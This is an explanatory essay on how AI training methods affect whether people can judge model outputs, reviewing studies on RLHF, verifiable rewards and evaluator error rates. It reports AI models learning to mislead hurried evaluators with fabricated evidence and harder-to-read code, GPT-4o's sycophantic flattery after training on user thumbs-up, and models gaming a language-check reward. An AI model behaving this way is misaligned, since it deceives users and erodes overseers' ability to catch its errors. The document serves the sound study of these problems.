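# How changes in AI training and design affect whether people can judge AI outputs

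## What it takes for a person to judge an AI output

AI systems produce programs, reports, proofs and videos, and the people who asked for them have to decide whether the result is good enough to use. For example, a hospital clerk asks an AI system for a program that finds duplicate patient records and merges them. The system returns eighty lines of code with a note that the program works, and a programmer at the hospital must accept or reject it. A program that merges only true duplicates will save weeks of clerical work, but if it also merges the records of two patients who share a name and date of birth, a doctor may read the wrong list of allergies.

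*Evaluability* is how easily and reliably a person can tell whether an output is good. The person who judges the output is the *evaluator*. At the hospital, the evaluator is the programmer, but elsewhere it may be a paid rater, a journal referee or an ordinary user. Developers keep changing how they train and run AI systems, and some of these changes make the output harder or easier for the programmer to judge, even though the system's aim is still to produce a program that merges duplicates.

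### Cost and reliability

Judging an AI output takes time, expertise and tools. For the merging program, that might mean an afternoon of reading, some knowledge of how duplicates get into the hospital's records, and a copy of the database on which a mistake does no harm. More time cannot always replace expertise, since a clerk with a free week still could not read the code. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI tools in regulated firms, measures the effort as the share of a tool's output that a person must still inspect. The reviewer starts with the outputs that have the lowest stated confidence. If a tool gives no confidence levels, the reviewer has nothing to sort by, so two tools that are right equally often can still take very different amounts of work to supervise.

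Reliability concerns whether the evaluator's verdicts are correct. Measuring it requires comparing each verdict with a *gold label*, the best available judgement of the output. For the merging program, this could be a record-by-record audit by senior staff. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects. Both are necessary, because an evaluator who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. Accuracy alone can hide frequent false positives, the more dangerous of the two errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that the AI model GPT-5.5, when judging other models' answers, was right in 70% of its verdicts and accepted 84% of correct answers, but also accepted 40% of wrong ones.

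Often nobody has a known correct answer to check a judgment against. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes supervising AI on hard tasks as a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, but one that is usually unavailable. Researchers then measure whether evaluators agree with each other. This is a weaker measure, since two reviewers can miss the same bug, and two competent reviewers can apply different standards. For example, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applied its own guidelines to 30 runs of AI systems that human annotators had marked as successful, and counted 8 of them as failures.

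Cost and reliability also depend on each other, because more checking usually catches more errors. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery through AI, writes the relation as

false positive rate = δ₀ × (w / w₀)^(−a)

where w is the effort spent on checking one candidate, δ₀ is the false positive rate at a reference effort w₀, and a describes how quickly extra effort pays. With a = 1, twice the effort halves the false positive rate. With a = ½, halving it takes four times the effort. The paper has computer time in mind, and the curve is an assumption, so it would be rash to read human hours off it. It does make clear why a false positive rate means little unless one also knows how long the evaluators had.

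### Changes in how developers train and run models

Most of these systems begin as a language model that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, a stage called *pre-training*. Developers have changed what they do after this stage, and how they run the finished model, several times.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Raters compare answers to the same request, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The score is a prediction of the raters' approval, so a wrong answer can score highly if it would convince them.

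In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program called a *checker* scores the model's outputs. For example, a checker can run a test suite on code, or compare the final answer to a maths problem against the known answer.

A *reasoning model* writes out a long series of intermediate steps before giving its final answer. Developers commonly train such models with RLVR, and they use more computing power per question than models that answer immediately. An evaluator may see only the final answer, or may also get the steps and have more to read.

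An *agent* is a model that acts through tools. After receiving an instruction, it issues a command, other software runs the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops. The full record of these steps is the *trajectory*. In the coding work that *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes, a trajectory contains the commands, the files the agent inspected, the tests it ran, its network use and its edits. An evaluator who sees only the final code cannot tell whether the agent worked out a fix itself or found the published one online.

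These are all algorithmic changes, meaning changes to the training method, the architecture (how the parts of the network connect) or the way developers run the model. Adding compute or data is a separate kind of change, which the review *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes as adding resources "under a fixed optimization recipe". The two can overlap. For example, a reasoning model uses more compute per answer, but it also needs training that makes the extra steps useful.

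A change in the training method can make outputs easier or harder to judge even when the system's aim stays the same, because the training score covers only some properties of an output and the others can drift. Leike reports that, when he was at OpenAI, his team trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct solutions. People had 45 seconds to say whether a given solution was right, and their accuracy fell as training went on. The team trained another model with the same aim of solving the problems correctly, but in a way that convinced a small checking model, which was itself learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones. With that training, people became more accurate and quicker, although the model performed well below the level the team thought it could reach. If people had been given ten minutes instead of 45 seconds, they might have judged the hard-to-follow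 solutions just as well, and the first kind of training would then have made their judgments slower rather than less reliable.

### Checking and producing

Much of the hope that people can supervise capable systems rests on an old intuition that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Sudoku is a simple example. Solving a puzzle requires testing many candidate digits against one another, but a child can check a completed grid in a few minutes, without error, by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

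A business plan, by contrast, is harder to judge than to write. An AI system can write a plan for a bakery in less than a minute, with a rent estimate and a sales forecast. Whether the plan is good depends on how many people in that street will buy bread there next winter. An experienced baker could reject a hopeless plan on sight, but she may have to open the shop to tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the similar example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. He also lists cases in the middle, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as calculating it.

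The sudoku differs from the bakery in its *specification*, the statement of what an output is supposed to do. The rules of sudoku are complete, and everything needed to apply them is on the page. Nobody could write such a statement for the bakery, and the evidence arrives only after the decision. Preparation can make a task more like the sudoku. As Wei points out, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for code. A layperson can see that photos load on a site like Instagram, but not that the site keeps private messages private, so Wei is too optimistic when he says that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site works.

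There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that checking is easier than producing as a general rule. Writing a program that is certain to stop is easy, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. The producer can write only programs whose behaviour is obvious, while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. An evaluator can respond by sending back anything too obscure to follow and asking for a clearer version, as people routinely do. This lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, since some of the obscure outputs were correct, and it works only if the evaluator notices the obscurity.

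Researchers disagree about whether current AI work is easier to judge than to produce. Leike claims that evaluation is easier than generation, particularly for AI alignment research. The Qwen Team think the reverse is becoming true for coding agents, because producing an elaborate candidate program has become easy, while the person who wants the program often cannot state every expectation until a failure exposes a missing one. The team argue from their experience training such agents and did not time people at the two jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents the same worry as an economic model, in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially while human time and slow feedback keep the cost of verifying it high. The widening gap between the two costs follows from those assumptions. The paper also remarks that chat, images and short pieces of code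 caught on first, and that people can judge those in seconds, which is easier to check against experience.

### Better outputs, harder errors

People easily confuse the quality of a model's outputs with the ability of evaluators to find its errors. A calculation with invented numbers keeps them apart. Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts (one minus the false negative rate), and f the false positive rate. Then

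share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

reviews per error caught = 1 / ((1 − p)(1 − f))

In the first formula, the denominator includes all outputs the evaluator accepts, and the numerator includes only the wrong ones. In the second, (1 − p)(1 − f) is the chance that an output is wrong and the evaluator notices.

Suppose the evaluator accepts 90% of correct outputs from each of two models. Model A is right half the time, and the evaluator accepts 20% of its errors. Model B is right 90% of the time, but its errors are subtle and the evaluator accepts 60% of them. A thousand reviews of each model would give these results.

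| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 450 | 810 |
| Correct, rejected | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong, accepted | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong, rejected | 400 | 40 |

Errors make up 18% of Model A's accepted outputs (100 of 550) and about 7% of Model B's (60 of 870), so anyone who relies on accepted outputs is better off with Model B. Even if the evaluator accepted all of Model B's errors, 11% of its accepted outputs would be wrong.

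The evaluator's performance has nevertheless got worse. The evaluator catches an error every 2.5 reviews with Model A, but only every 25 with Model B. If a review takes half an hour, the time needed to catch one error rises from an hour and a quarter to twelve and a half hours. Most of the outputs that the evaluator rejects from Model B are correct (90 out of 130). Because Model B's errors are subtler, the evaluator also accepts a larger share of them, and 7% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the evaluator accepted only 20% of Model B's errors, as with Model A, that figure would be about 2.4%.

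Published figures do not always distinguish the share of accepted outputs that were wrong from the share of wrong outputs that were accepted. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports a false positive rate of 0.27 because 8 of the 30 runs that annotators approved were failures. That figure is the share of approved runs that were wrong, and it does not measure what fraction of all the bad runs the annotators approved.

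The numbers for Models A and B are made up, but researchers have measured something similar with AI models as judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, a steeper rise than in the invented example. The weaker models' solutions often contained contradictions, which are easy to spot. A stronger model's wrong solution might miss a case early on and then follow consistently from that mistake, so it read well throughout.

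Model B's error rates may not carry over to people, but *EduPanel* (2026) shows that they are plausible for human experts. In that study, experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts missed 56% of the planted errors (the false positive rate) and flagged 10% of the correct assessments (the false negative rate). The study did not compare a weak system with a strong one, so it doesn't show whether these rates change as systems get stronger. Planted errors may also differ from the ones a system makes by itself, and Leike warns that it is difficult to make them look natural.

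### Separating training method from size and task

This evidence is hard to interpret because a newer model seldom differs from an older one in only one way. Its developers have usually changed the training method, made the model larger or trained it on more data, and people give it harder work. If evaluators miss more errors, any of these changes could be the reason.

Models also differ in the length of their answers, which can affect how many mistakes are caught. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), an AI error detector looked for mistakes in several models' answers to medical questions and caught fewer of them in longer answers. The median answer from OpenAI's o3 was 492 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 204 for OpenBioLLM, a weaker medical model. Length explained roughly 35% to 43% of the difference in catch rates between the answering models, and the rest is unexplained. Catch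 rates alone therefore don't show whether o3's mistakes were more subtle, because part of the difference came from the detector having more text to search.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that AI judges accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well the judges caught wrong ones. The strength of the model that wrote the solution mostly affected their judgments of wrong solutions. A study that reports only overall accuracy would mix the two effects. To compare the models on wrong solutions, the study used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the weak and strong models faced the same questions. Outside the laboratory, nobody keeps the questions the same for weak and strong models. People did not use early language models for arithmetic because the models failed at sums like 20 + 183, but later models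 could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people reason to start trusting them with sums.

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a training method is to train copies of one pre-trained model differently and give them all the same tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with nine pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same pre-training, but one was trained further. In the six BLOOM pairs, the further training used instructions for many tasks, and in the three LLaMA pairs it used methods that included RLHF. The further-trained models declined to answer, or gave no usable answer, much less often, and they gave wrong answers much more often. This changes the evaluator's task, because a plausible wrong answer takes effort to recognise and a non-answer does not. The study also asked people, mostly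 non-experts, to judge model outputs, and found few levels of difficulty at which they rarely mistook wrong answers for right ones. However, it plots those mistakes by question difficulty rather than by training method, and it leaves out reasoning models and models that use tools.

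## Training on human approval, and wrong answers that look right

One team measured how well people judge the same model's outputs before and after RLHF. People accepted a much larger share of wrong answers after RLHF, but a later group found faults in the training setup that may explain much of the increase. The concern that RLHF can produce wrong answers that look right does not depend on this experiment, because it follows from scoring answers by human approval.

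### How approval can reward a convincing mistake

Suppose a model answers a question about a long story and gives an argument for its answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores for that output:

- *True correctness* is what the developers actually want. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit.
- The *human rating* is the verdict of one person with limited time.
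- The *training reward* is the score that RLHF raises, usually a prediction of the human rating by a second model, the *reward model*.

Developers train on the prediction because the other two cost too much to collect for every output. The error this introduces has two parts:

training reward − true correctness = (training reward − human rating) + (human rating − true correctness)

A gap between the training reward and the human rating is fairly easy to notice. For example, researchers once trained a summarising model on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, and got barely readable summaries that any reader would reject. A gap between the human rating and correctness is more dangerous, because hurried people overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering. A reward model trained on their ratings can learn the same biases,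 and the next hurried person may also approve an answer that scores well because of them.

How strongly training favours such answers depends on how well the evaluators tell right from wrong. As before, let p be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept, and f the false positive rate. Then

approval rate = pt + (1 − p)f

In an invented example, a model is correct half the time (p = 50%), and evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers (t) and 40% of its wrong ones (f). They approve 60% of its answers overall. If the model becomes correct ten percentage points more often, approval rises to 64%. If its wrong answers become more convincing instead, and f rises by ten points, approval rises to 65%. Training on approval would then reward the more convincing errors slightly more than the gain in accuracy.

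More generally, raising accuracy (p) by one point adds (t − f) of a point to approval, and raising the false positive rate (f) by one point adds (1 − p) of a point. When evaluators can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, t and f are close together, so greater accuracy adds almost no approval. When the model is already right nine times in ten, a ten-point rise in f adds only one point of approval, because few of its answers are wrong. What a model learns also depends on which is easier for it, and a small model may be able to write a confident paragraph more easily than it can solve a hard problem.

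### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset and covered passages of around 5,000 tokens, which take about 15 minutes to read. The team kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers. The programming problems were algorithmic exercises from the APPS dataset, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of the exercise's tests, 34 on average.

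The team used two small models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programs. They first trained the models to imitate example answers, which produced the "before" versions, and then applied RLHF. For reading, they tried two reward models. The *task-specific* reward was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The *general* reward was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit requests and compare two models' answers.

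There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team used an automatic check instead. Because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the team rewarded a program for passing the exercise's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness correlated with human verdicts (0.49).

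The team hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

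| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups, so most of the extra approval did not reflect better answers. With the task-specific reward, people misjudged the trained model's answers more than half the time. The team calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly, so harder questions can't explain its increase. This restriction also means the rates are based on fewer than 250 questions.

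Evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before, but their judgments became less reliable. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a gullible few. On the reading questions, they rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one, and on programs they rose for 90%. The programming result is the least certain statistically, because it comes from only ten people and its p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05.

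The evaluators' comments help explain why they accepted wrong answers. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its fabrications more plausible. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up a passage with economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Someone with half an hour could have searched the text and found that the passage was not there.

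Training changed the model's programs in a similar way. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. The earlier version's wrong programs typically failed the first of these tests, while the trained version's could pass all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the exercise's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

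Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. This suggests that most of the damage came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Some outputs were still hard to judge. The reading model learned to choose the right option without learning to explain it, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. On programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence more closely matched whether the programs were correct.

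The team also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a text. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### A model that could not read the story

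The experiment was meant to show what happens under ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that it did. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. This may be because, during training, the published code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened version.

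The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story beyond what the argument quoted, so they could not check whether a quotation was real.

The answering model had almost no way to raise p in the approval formula, because it could not find out the right answer. Even if it had, its reward would have risen little, because the reward model could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The answering model could therefore learn little except how to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues put its accuracy in the original experiment at about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

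They then fixed the setup. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Accuracy rose along with the reward, so there was no longer any *reward hacking*, by which they mean the training reward going up while true correctness goes down.

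In a further test, they cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, and the reward hacking did not return. The missing story therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the reward hacking disappeared because of either the newer model or the new prompts, and they did not establish which.

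The repair covers only one of the three setups, reading with the general reward. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the group had a small academic budget. The group did not repair the setup with the task-specific reward, though its reward model also lacked the story. For programming, the group ran only small checks, which found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. These cuts are a weaker explanation for the result than the cuts to the stories, because they are milder and the reward still depended on whether the program passed two real tests. A tight token limit might still push a model towards dense, unreadable code.

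Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, and nobody has shown people the repaired model's wrong answers, which still make up more than a quarter of the total. Like the invented Model B, the repaired model could be right more often than its predecessor and still make errors that evaluators miss more often. Higher accuracy makes it less likely that RLHF taught the model mainly to persuade, but it doesn't reveal the false positive rate.

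Chandna and colleagues put their objections to the original team, who replied that they had deliberately used flawed rewards to study how they affect human judgement. The team said they had never instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or directly rewarded deception. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source, as earlier experiments had done. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that while the richest laboratories may be able to afford full-length texts, many companies can't. They still described the effect as unintended, but accepted that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

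Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't mention the cuts or the missing story. They add that the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

The reply is more convincing as a reason for withholding the story from the reward model than from the answering model. Plenty of people rate answers about documents they have not read, and a reward model without the story roughly imitates them. But a rater's lack of time does not explain why the answering model could not read the story, and a developer who wants a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it see them. The reading experiments are best taken as a study of what happens when a model cannot find the truth and the source of its reward cannot check it, so they are not grounds for expecting RLHF in general to raise false positives by 24 points.

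The criticism does not undermine the measurements of people, because they do not depend on how the model came to write as it did. Evaluators could read the passage and had money at stake, but they still accepted 65% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 41% before training. Better-written arguments for wrong answers can therefore mislead people who have three minutes to check them. It is still unclear whether well-run RLHF produces such arguments, and repeating the human study with the repaired model would be the most direct way to find out.

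### Training on feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and that this has happened in deployed products. But they think those cases came from user feedback, which differs from the feedback of hired raters. Users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, and may like an answer because it agrees with them.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main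 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

User approval then misled OpenAI a second time, when it was deciding whether to release the model. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It relied on the users' reaction and completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

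The OpenAI case is better evidence than a laboratory experiment that approval can be a poor guide to quality in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that users became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI gives no figures for correctness, and many of the problems concerned the tone of personal advice, where a correct answer is hard to define. The problem wasn't especially well hidden either, since some testers sensed it before the release and the company recognised it within days. The false answers in the reading experiment were harder to catch because each one looked fine by itself.

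### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models can persuade people when persuasion is the goal, which neither the reading experiment nor the GPT-4o episode shows. The preprint, from June 2026 and since extended, covers four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. They shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance.

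The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also showed almost no sign of noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

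If raters react to long answers in the same way, training on their approval would reward adding more claims, whether or not they are true. This is an inference, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not study raters. They measured changes in political opinion and, in the fourth experiment, donations to charity. A political position has no agreed correct answer, so a change of mind does not count as accepting a wrong one, even when some of the claims behind it are false. Unlike Wen and colleagues' evaluators, the participants were not asked to check the claims or paid for catching errors. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the AI systems to persuade and did not compare any model before and after RLHF, so their results can't show that training on approval made the models persuasive.

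The AI systems' effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. This fading matters less for evaluators, whose verdicts are usually used right away. The length and speed of the messages may matter more. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Shorter answers might help evaluators by leaving them fewer claims to check in the time they have, but the experiment did not measure whether people judged those claims better.

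## Training on automatic checks instead of human ratings

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a model's answer with a known solution and ignores the explanation. Persuasive errors therefore earn no reward, but training also doesn't reward making answers easy for people to follow unless the program measures that too.

### How RLVR works on one problem

Suppose a hospital keeps a list of waiting times in the same order as its list of patients. A training problem asks for a function that returns the median, or middle value, of such a list. The developers have a set of tests, each of which runs the function on a list and compares the result with the correct number. Training on this problem takes five steps:

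1. The model writes several attempts, say 16. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. The checker runs the tests on every attempt.
3. An attempt scores 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any.
4. The training software compares each score with the group's average.
5. The software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the attempts that scored above average, and less likely to write the others.

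The best-known account of this method is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained its reasoning models. For the comparison in step 4, DeepSeek used the *group-relative advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. An older method trained a second large model to predict how well each attempt would turn out and compared the attempt's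 score with that prediction, whereas this formula compares it with the scores of the other attempts.

The advantage applies equally to every part of an attempt, good or bad. Suppose one of the four passing functions finds the median by sorting the hospital's list of waiting times in place. It returns the right number, but the waiting times no longer match the patients. The tests check only the number, so this function gets the same +1.73 as one that leaves the list unchanged.

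DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. Its reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model marked its reasoning separately from its answer. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### What changes for human evaluators

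Anyone with the tests can repeat the check. A programmer who doubts the median function can run them again in a second, whereas repeating a rater's verdict requires another rater. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that claims are easier to audit when the system has an automatic check built in. But outsiders can use a check only if the developers publish what it needs. Of the 24 systems whose papers the survey examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a run.

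A check used in training may be missing when someone uses the model. For example, a clerk who asks for a program to merge patient records has no tests to show whether the program merges the right ones. DeepSeek chose problems that a checker could score and left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The training therefore improved the model most directly on work that was already easy to check.

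When an automatic checker scores the outputs, nobody has to read them during training. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs. Reading them at one minute each would take about 50 people a working year, and a single output could be tens of thousands of tokens long. Raters in RLHF see at least some of what the model writes, so they may notice a strange habit and mark it down, but in RLVR developers have to look for such habits themselves.

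RLVR also does not reward anything the checker does not measure, including readability and unstated wishes, such as leaving the hospital's list in order. The maths experiment that Leike described, in which people's accuracy fell as a model trained only for correct solutions, fits this pattern. R1-Zero is a clearer example.

### Reasoning in two languages

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek's reward did not depend on language, so mixing languages did not lower the score of an attempt with the right answer.

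*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) traced language switching to the RLVR stage. Models were given the maths problems in MATH500 in both Chinese and English. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose training included RLHF, switched languages on 8.8% of the Chinese problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from the same family trained with RLVR, switched on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but only 0.6% of the English ones. In a smaller model, switching became more common as training went on. Within a group of attempts at one problem, those that switched languages were more often correct, so they had higher advantages and training made them more likely.

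To reduce language mixing in R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a model with seven billion parameters, the language stayed consistent with this reward but became steadily less consistent during training without it. The reward left maths performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse.

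How restricting a model's language affects its accuracy also depends on the problems. When Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on the Chinese version of MATH500, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On fill-in problems from the Chinese university entrance examination, the same restriction improved its accuracy. Blocking a language in a finished model is harsher than training a model to avoid it, so the 5.6-point drop does not measure how much DeepSeek's reward lowers accuracy.

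It is less clear how much the reward improved the finished R1. Li and colleagues found that R1 switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems and R1-Zero on only 10.9%, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. They suggest that the difference may come from their test settings, which always chose the most likely next token. In their tests, R1 also wrote a smaller share of its text in the other language, 0.38% compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's reward counts words, not switches between languages, so R1 could score better on it and still switch more often.

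Mixed-language reasoning matters less to users who read only the answer. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages mostly in their intermediate steps and usually answered in the user's language. On hard problems, though, the answer can also be in the wrong language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two small reasoning models that could think in any language but were told to answer in a specific one. At the highest difficulty, consistency with the requested language fell below 90% in six of eight languages for one model and in seven for the other.

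Models can game a readability reward. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) used a language detector to reward a model for reasoning in the requested language, and a stronger AI model to reward the quality of the reasoning. The trained model often inserted just enough of the requested language to pass the language check and did much of its reasoning in English and Chinese. This mix was harder to read than reasoning written entirely in English would have been.

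DeepSeek also brought people back into the training process to make R1's reasoning readable. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, an AI model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. A model trained on these examples scored only 59.0% on the AIME problems, but further training brought the final, more readable R1 to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. Readable reasoning helps an evaluator only if it also makes errors easier to find. The examples also taught R1 to write "I" more often, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may create unwarranted trust in the model.

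### Why each kind of checker falls short

The language detector was cheap but easy to fool. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team list three qualities that a checking signal needs:

- *Scalability*: developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training.
- *Faithfulness*: the signal reflects what the user wants and not some narrow substitute.
- *Robustness*: the verdicts stay accurate on unusual outputs, and on outputs from a model that training has pushed to score highly.

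The team argue that most checkers have only two of these properties. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what a user wants, as with the median function that reorders the list. AI judges are scalable and can consider more of what the user wants, but a model can learn what raises their scores. For example, when DeepSeek trained a model using a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the model's performance on competitive programming fell. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive for millions of outputs. Their robustness also depends on having enough time, which the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment lacked.

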